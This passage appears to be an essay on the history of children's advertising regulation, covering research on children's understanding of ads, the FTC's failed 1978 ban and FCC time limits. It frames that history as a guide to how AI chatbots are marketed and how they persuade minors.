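# What Children's Advertising Regulation Can Teach About Marketing AI Products to Minors

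## What children understand about advertising and what regulators may do about it

Laws and industry codes limit how companies may advertise to children, who are too young to weigh a sales pitch as an adult would. Such regulation is older than broadcasting. In 1874 the British Parliament passed the Infants' Relief Act, which released fathers from debts their children had run up. Television made the concern permanent by letting the makers of toys, sweets and cereal address children directly. Since the 1970s governments have responded with bans, limits on advertising minutes, labelling rules and restrictions on collecting children's data, while companies have written their own codes. The question has most recently come up with AI chatbots. The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that advertising is now moving into products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

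A cereal commercial that interrupts a 10-year-old's cartoon lasts half a minute and looks like a commercial. But if a 13-year-old asks a chatbot how to clear up her skin and it recommends a face wash by name, the recommendation looks like the rest of the conversation, and she has no way of knowing whether anybody paid for it. Many users are younger than she is. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

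The girl may meet three kinds of selling. Promotion is the marketing of the AI product itself to minors, such as the social media video that led her to install the chatbot. In-product advertising is other firms' advertising inside the product, and the mention of the face wash would be an example if its maker had paid for it. In-product persuasion is the product's own attempts to keep her using it or paying for it, such as a reply that coaxes her to stay after she has said goodnight. A ban on paid mentions of face wash would not cover the video or the coaxing.

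### When children come to understand advertising

To understand an advertisement, a child must distinguish it from the programme around it and recognise its persuasive intent, meaning the advertiser's aim of changing what the viewer wants or does. Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004) reviewed the research on both abilities for the American Psychological Association (APA) in *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*. They concluded that most children under 4 or 5 cannot reliably tell a commercial from a programme, and often explain it as a scene in the show. Announcements between the two ("We'll be right back after these messages") generally do not help, probably because they look and sound like the programme. At 4 or 5, children begin to tell commercials from programmes, but by surface features, such as commercials being shorter or funnier. Most children younger than 7 or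 8 do not recognise persuasive intent. Watching more television does not seem to speed this up, since heavy viewers do no better than light viewers of the same age.

What children appear to understand about advertising depends a good deal on how researchers put the question. In a 1980 experiment that Wilcox and colleagues describe, children aged 3 to 6 watched a commercial and then pointed to a picture to show what it was meant to make them do. One picture showed a mother and child buying cereal in a supermarket, and the other showed a child watching television. About 80% chose the supermarket, which the experimenters took as evidence that the children grasped persuasive intent. Several attempts to repeat the result failed. Even a solid result would have shown only that young children connect commercials with buying, which they can do without suspecting that the message is one-sided.

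Studies that use a stricter test of understanding give much lower figures. Oates, Blades and Gunter, at Sheffield University, looked at whether children discussed advertising in terms of persuasion. No child did so at age 6, but one in four did at 8 and one in three at 10, according to *Children and commercial communications* (2014), a literature review on the website of the Advertising Association, a British industry body. By that measure, the 10-year-old with the cereal commercial probably knows that it is a commercial but does not think of it as an attempt to change her mind.

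Distinguishing selling intent from persuasive intent resolves part of the disagreement. *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?* (Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg, 2009) defines selling intent as the attempt to get people to buy, and persuasive intent as the attempt to do so indirectly, by changing what they believe or desire. The researchers showed 296 Dutch pupils aged 8 to 12 three commercials, and asked whether each one "wanted" them to buy the product and whether it wanted them to like it. On average, pupils answered yes to the question about buying for 2.5 of the 3 commercials, and to the question about liking for 1.9. Yes was always the right answer, so a child who simply agreed with adults would have scored full marks, and these figures probably overstate what the pupils understood. *Comparing children's and adults' cognitive advertising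 competences in the Netherlands* (2010), by the same researchers, covers Dutch children and 198 adults. By 9 or 10, most children recognised advertisements as well as adults did, but at 12 they still lagged behind adults in understanding both kinds of intent.

Newer studies mostly put the age at which children understand advertising's persuasive intent higher. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 articles published from 2010 onwards. In one Australian study, only 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds understood persuasive intent. A Belgian study put the figure at 1% for ages 7 to 9 and 12% for ages 10 to 12. But understanding does not rise with age as consistently as the APA's thresholds suggest. Among the studies that compared age groups, eight found that understanding rose with age, four found no significant effect, and one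 found that younger teenagers spotted a sponsored YouTube video more often than older ones. *Adolescents' perceptions of the credibility of informational content* (2024) also reports that younger adolescents identified advertisements about as well as older ones, even without a label.

Small samples may explain part of this. Two of the four studies that found no effect of age tested only 79 children aged 6 to 9 and 51 aged 8 to 10, so they could easily have missed a trend. The other two are harder to dismiss. They tested 326 children aged 8 to 13 and 175 aged 7 to 13, and found no significant difference between younger and older children in understanding the advertiser's aims. Most of the comparisons involved children under 12, so there is little evidence on how understanding develops in the teenage years. Wilcox and colleagues gave their threshold as a minimum, writing that mature comprehension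 arrives "no earlier than" 7 or 8. Many rules stop protecting children at 12, but Packer and colleagues found no evidence for a cut-off there.

### Why understanding does not bring resistance

Researchers use the term advertising literacy for the ability to recognise advertising, understand its purpose and use that understanding to resist it. There is little evidence that children who recognise advertising and understand its purpose will use that understanding to resist it, though much policy assumes they will.

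Rozendaal and colleagues tested whether understanding advertising makes children less susceptible to it. Children who saw more television advertising wanted advertised products more, and exposure accounted for about 10% of the variation in desire. Neither recognising advertisements nor understanding selling intent weakened that link. Understanding persuasive intent weakened it among 10- to 12-year-olds but strengthened it among younger children. This was a single survey with short and rather unreliable scales, so it cannot establish cause and effect.

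Packer and colleagues pooled nine later experiments and found that young people who saw advertising for products such as fast food or e-cigarettes liked the brand or product more than those who saw no advertising or something neutral. The difference was modest, about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and appeared both above and below age 12, although results varied widely between studies. Seven studies tested whether children who understood advertising better were less affected by it. Five found no such protection, and two found some.

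*Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* (2011) offers an explanation. Modern advertising works mostly through feeling, with jokes, music and likeable characters, and children take it in without much deliberate thought. Knowledge about advertising helps only a child who stops to apply it, and stopping takes self-control that is still developing. *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses* (2016) adds that children who have the knowledge often fail to use it unprompted. There is a little direct evidence about self-control. Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020) found that bringing advertising knowledge to mind went with a stronger unconscious desire for the product, except in children who were good at holding back an impulse, for whom it went with a weaker desire. The study included only 48 children, aged 10 to 13, and found no effect on the desire they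 reported.

Teenagers show the same gap. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, showed 3,149 Taiwanese students aged 15 to 18 a social media post in which friends share an alcohol-free Heineken at a birthday party. Some saw it without any disclosure, some with hashtags such as "#Ad" at the end, and some with both the hashtags and an opening sentence that named the sponsor. The share who recognised an advertisement rose from 65% with no disclosure to 69% with hashtags and 80% with both. Intention to buy barely changed, at 1.96, 2.00 and 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 4. Adults may not resist advertising well either, at least with chatbots. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) suggests that people easily overlook a paid mention in a reply.

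Older teenagers talk more critically about advertising. Rogova, Plotnikova and colleagues (2026) interviewed 60 children in Kazakhstan for *Digital food advertising exposure and perceptions among school-age children*. The 7- to 10-year-olds found food advertisements fun, while the 15- to 17-year-olds often dismissed them as repetitive. Yet the oldest group also said more often than the 11- to 14-year-olds that they wanted to try or buy the product, and that they would decide for themselves. The sample is small, but it shows that scorn for advertisements can coexist with wanting the product.

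Packer and colleagues conclude that seeing fewer advertisements is likely to protect young people better than labels or lessons would. That is an inference, because their review excluded studies of labels and lessons. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a lesson in advertising literacy to a disclosure lowered people's intention to buy more than the disclosure alone did. Teaching may therefore do something that a label cannot, though how long the effect lasts is a separate question.

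### What American law lets a regulator forbid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. Beales (2004), then head of its consumer protection bureau, explained both terms in a speech on advertising to children.

An advertisement is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at children by how an ordinary child would understand it. The agency challenged commercials that showed a ballerina doll spinning on her toes unassisted, because a child would expect the doll to do that at home and it could not.

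A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In the early 1990s, television commercials featuring Santa Claus and Popeye urged children to call premium-rate numbers to talk to the character and receive prizes. A call cost $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each additional minute, so a ten-minute call added $6.05 to the parents' phone bill. The FTC called this unfair because the parents could not control the charges.

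Neither definition easily covers the cereal commercial. If the toy really is in the box and the commercial makes no false claim, the case for deception is weak. Beales argued that the commercial isn't unfair either, because parents buy the food and can say no, and pestering, though annoying, is not an injury in the legal sense. Wilcox and colleagues call advertising aimed at children under 7 or 8 "inherently unfair" because it exploits their inability to see the persuasive intent. They use the word in its ordinary moral sense, which differs from the statute's. That difference is a large part of why the FTC's 1978 proposal to ban television advertising to young children, which rested on this kind of research, had such trouble. Beales's argument weakens as children get older and spend their own money. Wilcox and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate that American children aged 14 and under spent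 $24 billion themselves and influenced another $190 billion of family spending.

Any government restriction must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects advertising as speech. Courts apply a test that the Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). A government may ban advertising outright if it is misleading or concerns something illegal. To restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product, the government must have a substantial interest, the restriction must directly advance that interest, and it must go no further than necessary. The last condition is hard to meet for rules that protect children, because adults see the same advertisements. In 2001 the Court struck down a Massachusetts rule that banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school. It accepted that preventing under-age smoking was a compelling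 aim, but the rule also kept truthful information from adults, who may lawfully smoke. An industry code does not have to pass this test, since the First Amendment binds governments and not companies.

### Four meanings of "effective"

People who say that a rule on children's advertising worked may mean any of four things. The easiest to check is compliance, whether companies did what the rule required. Beales gives the example of the American alcohol industry, whose code barred advertisements from media where at least half the audience was under 21. The FTC found in 1999 that only half the companies complied, and in 2003 it put compliance at 99%. The companies' conduct changed, but the code still allowed them to advertise in a magazine with 45% of its readers under 21.

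Compliance with a rule may not reduce children's exposure to the restricted kind of advertising, because advertisers can move it to a place or form the rule does not cover (displacement). The European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from showing minors advertisements chosen by profiling them. When Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran simulated teenage and adult accounts on TikTok, they saw no sign of profiling in the formal advertisements shown to the teenage accounts. But influencers' paid posts and other promotional videos, which fall outside the Act's definition of an advertisement, closely matched the teenage accounts' simulated interests. The audit used only three pairs of accounts over ten days, so it shows that the gap exists but not how large it is.

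Regulators usually hope that less exposure to advertising will lead to less buying, and the link has experimental support. In a study that Wilcox and colleagues single out for its realism, researchers controlled the commercials shown to 5- to 8-year-olds at a two-week summer camp. Some children saw advertisements for fruit and fruit juice and others for sweets and a sugary drink, and what they saw affected what they chose to eat and drink. Outside a camp, researchers have to rely on purchase records or children's requests to their parents, both of which also change with prices and fashions, regardless of any rule.

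Reducing harm is the purpose of regulation, and the hardest of the four to demonstrate. Some harms are immediate. In one 1970s survey, more than half of children said they had argued or become angry when a parent refused a toy they had asked for. Tooth decay and excess weight take years to develop and have many causes besides advertising, so a rule could reduce them somewhat without anyone being able to detect the effect.

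## The American attempt to ban television advertising to young children

Concern about tooth decay drew the FTC into children's television in the 1970s. Three advocacy groups, Action for Children's Television (ACT), the Center for Science in the Public Interest and Consumers Union, petitioned the agency to restrict advertising for sugary foods. According to UCSF's *FTC Children's Advertising*, a University of California collection of the hearing records, they wanted no commercials for sugared snacks on programmes directed at children, or on any programme where children made up at least half the audience. ACT's own goals went further and included a total ban on commercials in programmes for young audiences, according to a reporter in *Children + TV Ads*, a broadcast of the American television news programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

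FTC staff took the idea further in a 346-page report in February 1978. They argued that children could not see the persuasive intent of commercials, that commercials led them to eat more sugary food, and that the usual economic defences of advertising, such as its value as information, did not apply to children (MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, *Three Rules and a Constitution*). Tracy Westen, who ran the proceeding as deputy director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, recalls the figures that impressed the staff in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006). Children saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugared products, and half of all 15-year-olds never saw a dentist.

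The agency's commissioners voted on 28 February 1978 to begin writing a rule, and in April they published three proposals:

- A ban on all television advertising, for any product, where "a significant proportion" of the audience was too young to know what a commercial is for. The staff took this to mean children under 8.
- A ban on television advertising for the foods most dangerous to teeth, where a significant proportion of the audience was aged 8 to 11.
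- For other sugared foods advertised to those older children, a requirement that advertisers pay for balancing messages about nutrition or health.

The FTC also invited comments on milder measures, such as fewer commercials or limits on host-selling (a programme's character selling to its audience), but these got little attention. The notice did not put a number on "significant proportion", and defining that term turned out to be the hardest part of the effort.

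### Why the FTC relied on unfairness

The FTC could write rules only against unfair or deceptive practices, and in 1978 its definition of unfairness was much looser than the three-part injury test it uses now. The agency considered whether a practice offended public policy as established by statutes and courts, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury to consumers. It had set out these criteria in a 1964 rule on cigarette warnings, and the Supreme Court had endorsed them in 1972. A 1975 statute confirmed that the agency could use rules to regulate whole industries.

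Those criteria suited the case against children's advertising well. Westen lists ways the law already treated children as unable to look after their own interests. A minor can back out of a contract, states set minimum ages for work and marriage, and a homeowner must fence a swimming pool because a child may wander in. The staff could argue that selling to a 5-year-old offended the same long-standing policy and that decayed teeth were the injury, without having to show that any commercial was false.

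It was harder to show that a truthful cereal commercial was deceptive, so the staff relied on what the commercial left out. The FTC had earlier stopped advertisers from dressing actors as doctors, because viewers would assume that real doctors recommended the product. Westen argues that, by the same reasoning, an advertisement deceives a child who does not know that it is an advertisement, whatever it says. This argument works for a 4-year-old, but a 10-year-old knows that she is watching a commercial, so the missing fact would have to be the risk to her teeth.

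Accounts differ on how much the FTC relied on unfairness and how much on deception. Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The "kid vid" crusade*, write that it relied primarily on unfairness, which had few precedents, when it could have used deception, a well-established ground with tighter limits. Westen calls deception "a key legal basis". The FTC formally alleged both, but its proposals for older children relied more on unfairness because those children understood that ads were trying to sell them something. The staff's objection was that they could not weigh a sweet taste now against a dental filling later.

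### The nanny editorial and the lawsuit

The day after the commissioners voted, *The Washington Post*, which usually supported the FTC, called the proposal a "preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny". Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, described the damage in his 1981 lecture *Stoning the National Nanny*. He had expected few members of Congress to side with sellers of junk food against children, and had presented the rule as a defence of the family. After the editorial, his opponents could present it as the government taking over from parents. He conceded that the nanny charge was "at least, arguable".

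Industry raised $16 million to fight the proposal, equal to a quarter of the FTC's annual budget. Makers of cereal, sugar, sweets and toys opposed it, as did broadcasters, who stood to lose the advertising. Farmers joined them because their wheat went into the cereal. Tobacco companies did not advertise to children, but they also joined because, Westen writes, they were convinced they would be next.

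In May 1978 four trade associations asked Pertschuk to withdraw from the proceeding. They mainly cited a speech he had given to an ACT conference the previous November, in which he said that advertisers exploit children's credulity and that sugared foods may harm them. He refused, and the other commissioners supported him. The associations sued, joined by the cereal maker Kellogg. In the D.C. District Court's *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), Judge Gesell held that Pertschuk had "conclusively prejudged factual issues" and barred him from taking part.

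Gesell took his standard from a case about a charm school. An earlier FTC chairman had publicly mocked advertisements that promised to turn pupils into air hostesses while the FTC's case against such a school was pending before him. The courts had held that an official must step aside if a disinterested observer might conclude that he had "in some measure" decided the facts in advance.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed Gesell in December 1979 in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The court reasoned that a company deserves something close to a neutral judge when the FTC tries a case, because the agency is deciding what that company did. But a rule sets policy for everyone, using general facts such as whether young children understand commercials, and nobody can write one without having and expressing opinions.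 The court therefore held that a commissioner must withdraw from a rulemaking only on clear and convincing evidence of "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. Pertschuk's speech did not meet that test. He had given it before the FTC proposed anything, and had ended it by calling for an open-minded analysis.

The associations' court challenge failed in June 1980, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the legal database Leagle. By Westen's account, Pertschuk later withdrew anyway to make sure the proceeding looked fair. His withdrawal left four commissioners and meant the rule's strongest supporter no longer had a vote.

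### Congress steps in

Children's advertising was only one of the issues on which the FTC faced opposition in Congress. The agency was also writing rules for funeral directors and used-car dealers and investigating insurers, and each industry had allies there. Pertschuk admits that he had neglected the members who controlled his budget. By the autumn of 1979, the committees in charge of spending were threatening to withhold all the agency's funding until Congress passed a new law on its powers.

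Press opinion then swung back, and newspapers, including the *Post*, attacked Congress for doing favours for lobbyists. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast footage of senators championing one industry after another. President Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the FTC. On 24 April 1980 he met the congressional negotiators and gave them his terms, and they backed down on most points. The agency's funding still lapsed, and it shut briefly. Beales recalls newspaper stories of FTC lawyers packing the files of active investigations into boxes.

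The FTC Improvements Act of 1980 allowed the children's advertising proceeding to continue, but only on the theory that the advertising was deceptive. Senator Robert Packwood interrupted the press conference announcing the deal on the Act to predict "a generation of kids with rotten teeth and cancerous lungs".

### The audience arithmetic

On 31 March 1981, after collecting more than 60,000 pages of written comments and 6,000 pages of hearing transcripts, the staff recommended ending the rulemaking. They still concluded that children aged 6 and under, a slightly younger group than they had started with, could not understand or evaluate the persuasive message of a commercial. A warning would not help, because those children would not understand it either. The only remaining option was a ban, which needed a way to identify the commercials it covered.

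The obvious method was to ban advertising on programmes where young children made up more than a certain share of the audience. According to Beales, the staff found that for children aged 2 to 6, a 50% threshold would have covered only one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, a well-regarded children's show. Lowering the threshold to 30% would have added no others. At 20%, the ban would have covered 24 network programmes, most of them on weekend mornings.

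The shares were so low because hardly any programme attracts only small children. Suppose 60% of a cartoon's viewers are spread evenly across ages 2 to 11, and the rest are teenagers and adults. Ages 2 to 6 are half of that range, so that age group makes up 30% of the audience, even though the cartoon is plainly for children.

A 20% threshold would have left most of the commercials young children saw on the air, because they did only 13% of their viewing on weekend mornings. Yet up to 80% of the viewers of the affected programmes would have been older than the children whose limitations justified the ban. Broadcasters also argued that advertising paid for children's programmes, so the ban would penalise whichever ones were best at attracting small children. Westen privately thought the broadcasting regulator could require stations to show children's programmes without commercials, but the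 FTC had no say over that.

The network figures came from a study that John Abel of Michigan State University filed in November 1978. Abel (1979) sent further tables at the hearing officer's request. *An Analysis of Exposure to Non-Network Television Advertising* (Beales, 1978), by an economist on the FTC's staff, found much the same for commercials on local stations. Education Week (1982) reported another researcher's survey, which found that *Captain Kangaroo* was the only regularly scheduled weekday programme on commercial television designed for young people.

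The staff also considered judging commercials or programmes by whom they were aimed at. Westen says that they could not decide whether "aimed at" referred to the advertiser's intention or to the effect. He also says that the programme most popular with young children was *I Love Lucy*, a comedy for adults, so a ban based on popularity would have covered it and missed the Saturday cartoons. That is a good objection to a popularity rule, but a regulator who looked at content would not confuse the comedy with the cartoons. The staff's better objection to a content test was that programmes and commercials that appealed to 5-year-olds also appealed to 9-year-olds.

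The FTC's analysis of 2004 viewing suggests that audiences had changed, at least for children aged 2 to 11, although Beales wrote that year that there was little reason to think so. These children got about half of their food advertising, and a third of all their television advertising, from programmes where children made up at least half the audience. The figures do not justify the original ban, because they cover a wider age group than the staff's 2 to 6, but by then a rule on food commercials for all children under 12 would have reached much of the food advertising that children saw. Without such a rule, children's exposure to paid commercials had fallen only slightly, from 19,700 a year in 1977 to 18,300 in 2004, according to RBR's *FTC finds changes in children's advertising exposure*.

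### Why the sugar rules failed too

Audience shares were less of an obstacle to the two proposals on sugary food, which covered older children, but the staff had trouble with evidence and definitions. They found little evidence that television advertising made children eat more sugary food, and no conclusive evidence on whether it changed their attitudes to nutrition. Westen says they could not show that soft drink advertising had the lasting effect on attitudes that would have justified making advertisers pay for health messages.

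The staff also could not say which foods to ban. How much a food rots teeth depends on how often people eat it and how long it sticks, as well as on its sugar content. A ban based on the risk of decay might have stopped commercials for raisins while allowing them for fizzy drinks. Potato crisps turned out to be among the worst foods for teeth. The staff tried to write a definition of sweets based on chocolate, then found a Swedish study that seemed to link chocolate with less decay. They concluded that no method of measuring the risk had enough scientific support to justify a government rule.

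Children's tooth decay fell sharply even without a ban. The share of children aged 6 to 17 with no cavities in their permanent teeth rose from 26% when the rulemaking began to 55% about two decades later. Beales credits better dental care and fluoridated water, among other causes, and says that advertising for sugary food was "clearly not a factor". The figures cannot show whether decay would have fallen further with a ban.

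### Politics, law or arithmetic

Westen thinks the FTC ended the proceeding mainly for political reasons, though he also sees serious drafting problems. Pertschuk is more suspicious of the drafting problems. He said it was not surprising, after what Congress had done to the agency, that the staff "discovered" that no remedy was feasible. MacLeod and colleagues disagree. They compare the staff's 1978 and 1981 reports and find that the later one is a careful review of the evidence, with no sign that politics decided the matter, though they accept that political pressure prompted the care.

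The staff would hardly have admitted in an official report that they had given in to Congress, so the lack of any hint of this proves little. The order of events is better evidence. Abel filed his audience study a year and a half before Congress passed the 1980 Act, and even under a friendly Congress, *Captain Kangaroo* would still have been the only program with a large share of young children in its audience. However, Westen says that by March 1981, after Ronald Reagan's election, there were clearly no longer enough votes for a rule, and that the staff then wrote their report as a "message in a bottle" for future campaigners.

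The staff's standards had also shifted. In 1978 they knew that any line between young and older audiences would be imperfect, but thought the FTC could draw one anyway. In 1981 they treated that imperfection as a reason to stop. Part of the change surely came from learning how poorly a line would separate the two audiences, and the rest looks political. Politics therefore explains when the proceeding ended, though a ban on advertising to the youngest children would probably have failed anyway because of the audience figures.

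Mnookin and Foote emphasise the legal theory and a chairman who spoke of "setting legal theory aside" because he was convinced that children's advertising was "inherently unfair". Congress aimed its restriction at unfairness, which supports their view. But the staff could still rely on deception for ten months after the Act, and this did not help, because a ban based on deception would have needed the same list of programmes.

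Beales sees overreach as the main lesson. He argues that the FTC has done well when it tackled things parents could not control, such as charges on their phone bills, and badly when it tried to do the parents' job. This argument accounts for the *Post*'s hostility and how easily it spread, but is less convincing about what parents could do in 1978. Beales points to cable channels and recorded programmes as alternatives, yet by his own figures only 1% of American households had a video recorder in 1980 and 20% had cable.

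Westen's one tactical regret is that the FTC put all its remedies into a single proceeding, which united every possible opponent. Toy makers, for instance, would have had no stake in a rule about sugar alone. The petitioners' narrower request would have made fewer opponents, although it would still have required a definition of a sugared snack.

### What the law still forbids

The 1980 restriction survives as section 18(h) of the FTC Act. It bars the FTC from issuing any rule on the basis that children's advertising is unfair, either in the children's advertising proceeding pending in 1980 "or in any substantially similar proceeding". The clause does not define "substantially similar". A new general ban on commercials aimed at young children would almost certainly qualify, while a rule about how companies bill families for children's purchases probably would not.

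The wording covers only rules based on unfairness. The FTC can still write a rule on children's advertising if it can show deception, and it can bring unfairness cases against individual companies, as it did over the Popeye telephone lines. Congress can also order a specific rule. A 1992 statute led the FTC to ban advertising of premium-rate numbers to children under 12, except for genuine educational services, and to require advertisements aimed at 12- to 17-year-olds to say that callers need a parent's permission.

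The proceeding also changed the legal meaning of unfairness. In December 1980, trying to save its authority, the FTC told Congress that it would stop asking whether a practice was immoral or unethical and would focus on injury to consumers. Congress wrote the injury test into the statute in 1994 and allowed public policy to count as evidence of unfairness, but not as the primary basis for finding it. The staff's 1978 argument relied heavily on the law's long history of protecting minors. Today that history could support an unfairness case, but the FTC would first have to prove injury.

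## Advertising limits on American children's television

While the FTC was trying and failing to ban commercials aimed at young children, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was already limiting them. The FCC licenses television stations, which must serve the public interest in return for their scarce frequencies. It therefore did not have to prove that a commercial was unfair or deceptive. It could tell stations what it expected, and a station that ignored these expectations risked trouble renewing its licence.

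In 1971, after a petition from ACT, the FCC opened an inquiry into children's television. According to Weintraub's *The Protection of Commercial Speech and the Regulation of Children's Television* (1988), broadcasters worried that the FCC might adopt ACT's proposals, so they tightened the code of their trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB). In 1972 the NAB cut the time allowed for commercials and other non-programme material in children's programmes from 16 minutes an hour to 12.

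The FCC built on the code in a 1974 policy statement. The agency expected stations to limit advertising to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 9.5 at weekends, separate commercials clearly from programmes, and stop host-selling. It also wanted them to end "tie-ins", in which performers used or mentioned a sponsor's product during the show. The time limits were voluntary, but a station that exceeded them risked an FCC review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Will Review Kidvid Ad Policy*.

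The FCC refused campaigners' request to remove commercials from children's programmes because it thought the separation principle would protect children well enough. This principle requires that children be able to tell where the programme ends and the advertisement begins. But the FCC had also concluded that very young children could not distinguish conceptually between the two, and marking the boundary does little to help a child who cannot make that distinction.

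### Tests of separators and host-selling

The networks marked the boundary between programmes and commercials with separators, short announcements that the programme would return after the commercials. In 1979 Edward Palmer and Cynthia McDowell published an experiment with kindergarten and first-grade pupils, aged about 5 to 7. The children watched recorded programmes with commercials, some with the networks' separators and some without. The researchers stopped the tape at intervals and asked whether the last thing on screen was part of the show or a commercial. Children who had seen separators did no better than those who had not. Most of the later experiments that Wilcox and colleagues reviewed had similar results.

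The rule against host-selling has better support. In a 1988 experiment by the communication researcher Dale Kunkel, children aged 4 to 5 and 7 to 8 watched identical commercials, either during a programme starring the same characters or during one starring others. Both age groups found it harder to tell commercial from programme when the characters matched. The commercial also influenced the older children more favourably in that case, although children start to recognise persuasive intent at around that age.

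Because the commercials were identical, the difference must have come from where they ran. The FCC asked stations to move a character's commercial away from that character's show. Kunkel's comparison was close to that change and suggests that it reduces confusion. He did not test whether a cartoon starring a toy sells the toy without any commercial.

### Deregulation and the toy programmes

The voluntary system ended in the early 1980s. The Justice Department had sued the NAB in 1979 for breaking antitrust law, and in 1982 a federal court ruled against the code's ban on advertising two or more products in a commercial shorter than a minute. The NAB then settled the rest of the case by abandoning the whole code, including its protections for children. ACT asked the court to preserve those protections, but the court expected competition between stations to serve the same purpose.

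In 1984 the FCC dropped all its limits on television advertising time. It expected viewers to stop watching stations that carried too many commercials, and advertisers to then stop buying time on them. This is reasonable for adults, but a 5-year-old who thinks a commercial is part of the cartoon is unlikely to change channels because of it. The FCC's report did not mention children, and the agency did not confirm that the change applied to their programmes until the NAB asked. In 1987 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the FCC. As Weintraub recounts, the judges found that the agency had offered "neither facts nor analysis" to show that its earlier concerns were mistaken.

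By then toy companies were using the programmes themselves to promote toys. Mattel had tried this in 1969 with *Hot Wheels*, a cartoon named after its line of small cars. According to Carpenter on the History Channel's website, ACT argued that the show mainly served to sell the cars. After a rival toy maker complained, the FCC told stations to count part of the programme as advertising. Once that policy was gone, toy-based cartoons multiplied. In 1985 they filled six and a half of the three networks' combined 12 hours between 8 a.m. and noon on Saturdays, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Show-length ads*. Three years later, Weintraub cited an estimate of 75 such programmes, including *Transformers* and *Strawberry Shortcake*.

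Toys had usually followed a successful character, but now a company could plan the toy and the show together. Multinational Monitor (1987) reprints a trade advertisement in which Mattel assured shops that "our daily television show will keep He-Man running strong". Some deals also gave stations a direct reason to take part. In one that reached court, a toy maker supplied a station with the programme in exchange for advertising time. The FCC did not think the station had to name the toy maker as sponsor, but the appeals court disagreed.

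Congress passed a bill in 1988 to restore the time limits, but it did not become law because President Reagan declined to sign it. Its sponsors had deliberately left out toy-based programmes. Representative Edward Markey, a sponsor, said the definitions were difficult and perhaps better left to the FCC and the courts.

### The 1990 Act and its definition

The Children's Television Act of 1990 made the time limits law. In programmes made for children aged 12 and under, stations may show at most 10.5 minutes of commercials an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. The weekend limit was a minute higher than in 1974. The limits do not apply to a quiz show that children happen to watch, according to *Children's Television Act* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office. The Act covers cable operators as well as broadcast stations, and the FCC later extended the limits to satellite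 services.

The 1990 Act covers programmes made for children and treats everyone up to 12 alike. Regulators therefore don't need to calculate how many young children are watching, a difficulty that helped defeat the FTC's proposed ban. Misclassifying a borderline programme also does less harm under a time limit than under a ban, since a family comedy wrongly classed as a children's show would at worst lose a few commercials.

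Congress also told the FCC to deal with what critics called program-length commercials, and the result depended on how the FCC defined them. In 1974 the FCC had applied the term to a programme "interwoven with, and in essence auxiliary to, the sponsor's advertising", which requires a judgement about the programme's purpose. The FCC proposed using that definition again in 1990, according to the University of Oregon's *Program-Length Commercials*, but the following year it defined a program-length commercial as a programme associated with a product "in which commercials for that product are aired". The term also covered a programme that advertised a product within the show itself without the required separation. In either case the whole programme counts as advertising time, which puts it far over the limit.

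The Los Angeles Times' *And on Kids TV* (1991) illustrates the new rule with *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, a cartoon whose heroes were also sold as toys. If a station shows a half-hour episode on a Saturday and includes a commercial for the Turtle figures, all 30 minutes count as advertising, and the law allows only 5.25. If the station replaces that commercial with one for a doll and runs the Turtle commercial during a different programme later that morning, none of the cartoon counts, even though a child who watches both programmes sees the same cartoon and the same commercial. The rule does not depend on who paid for the cartoon or whether a toy company designed it to sell figures, so most toy programmes could continue unchanged.

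Advocates had wanted a definition that looked at whether the merchandise was planned along with the show. Andrew Schwartzman of the Media Access Project, a public-interest law group, said this would separate Mickey Mouse and Big Bird from GI Joe and He-Man. The FCC rejected such proposals, saying they raised First Amendment problems or threatened excellent programmes such as *Sesame Street*, which also sells toys. Rostron (1996) argues in *Return to Hot Wheels* that the agency avoided the problem Congress had given it and then wrongly described its new policy as consistent with its earlier rulings. The 1969 *Hot Wheels* decision supports him, because in that case the FCC objected to the show's content as well as the commercials around it. But the concern about *Sesame Street* was fair, because a test based on merchandising would have had to distinguish programmes funded by toys from programmes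 that led to toys, and by 1990 many companies were doing both at once.

The FCC applied the same definition strictly, even to trivial appearances. In 1998 a commercial for a Disney videotape ran during *Quack Pack*, a cartoon featuring Donald Duck. Donald appeared on the tape's box for two seconds, and the FCC held that this turned the whole show into a program-length commercial, according to Eggerton's *FCC Reaffirms Program-Length Commercial Definition*. In a later case, the FCC reached the same conclusion about a Pokémon program because part of the word "Pokémon" was visible for slightly more than a second in a Game Boy commercial.

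### Who reported the violations

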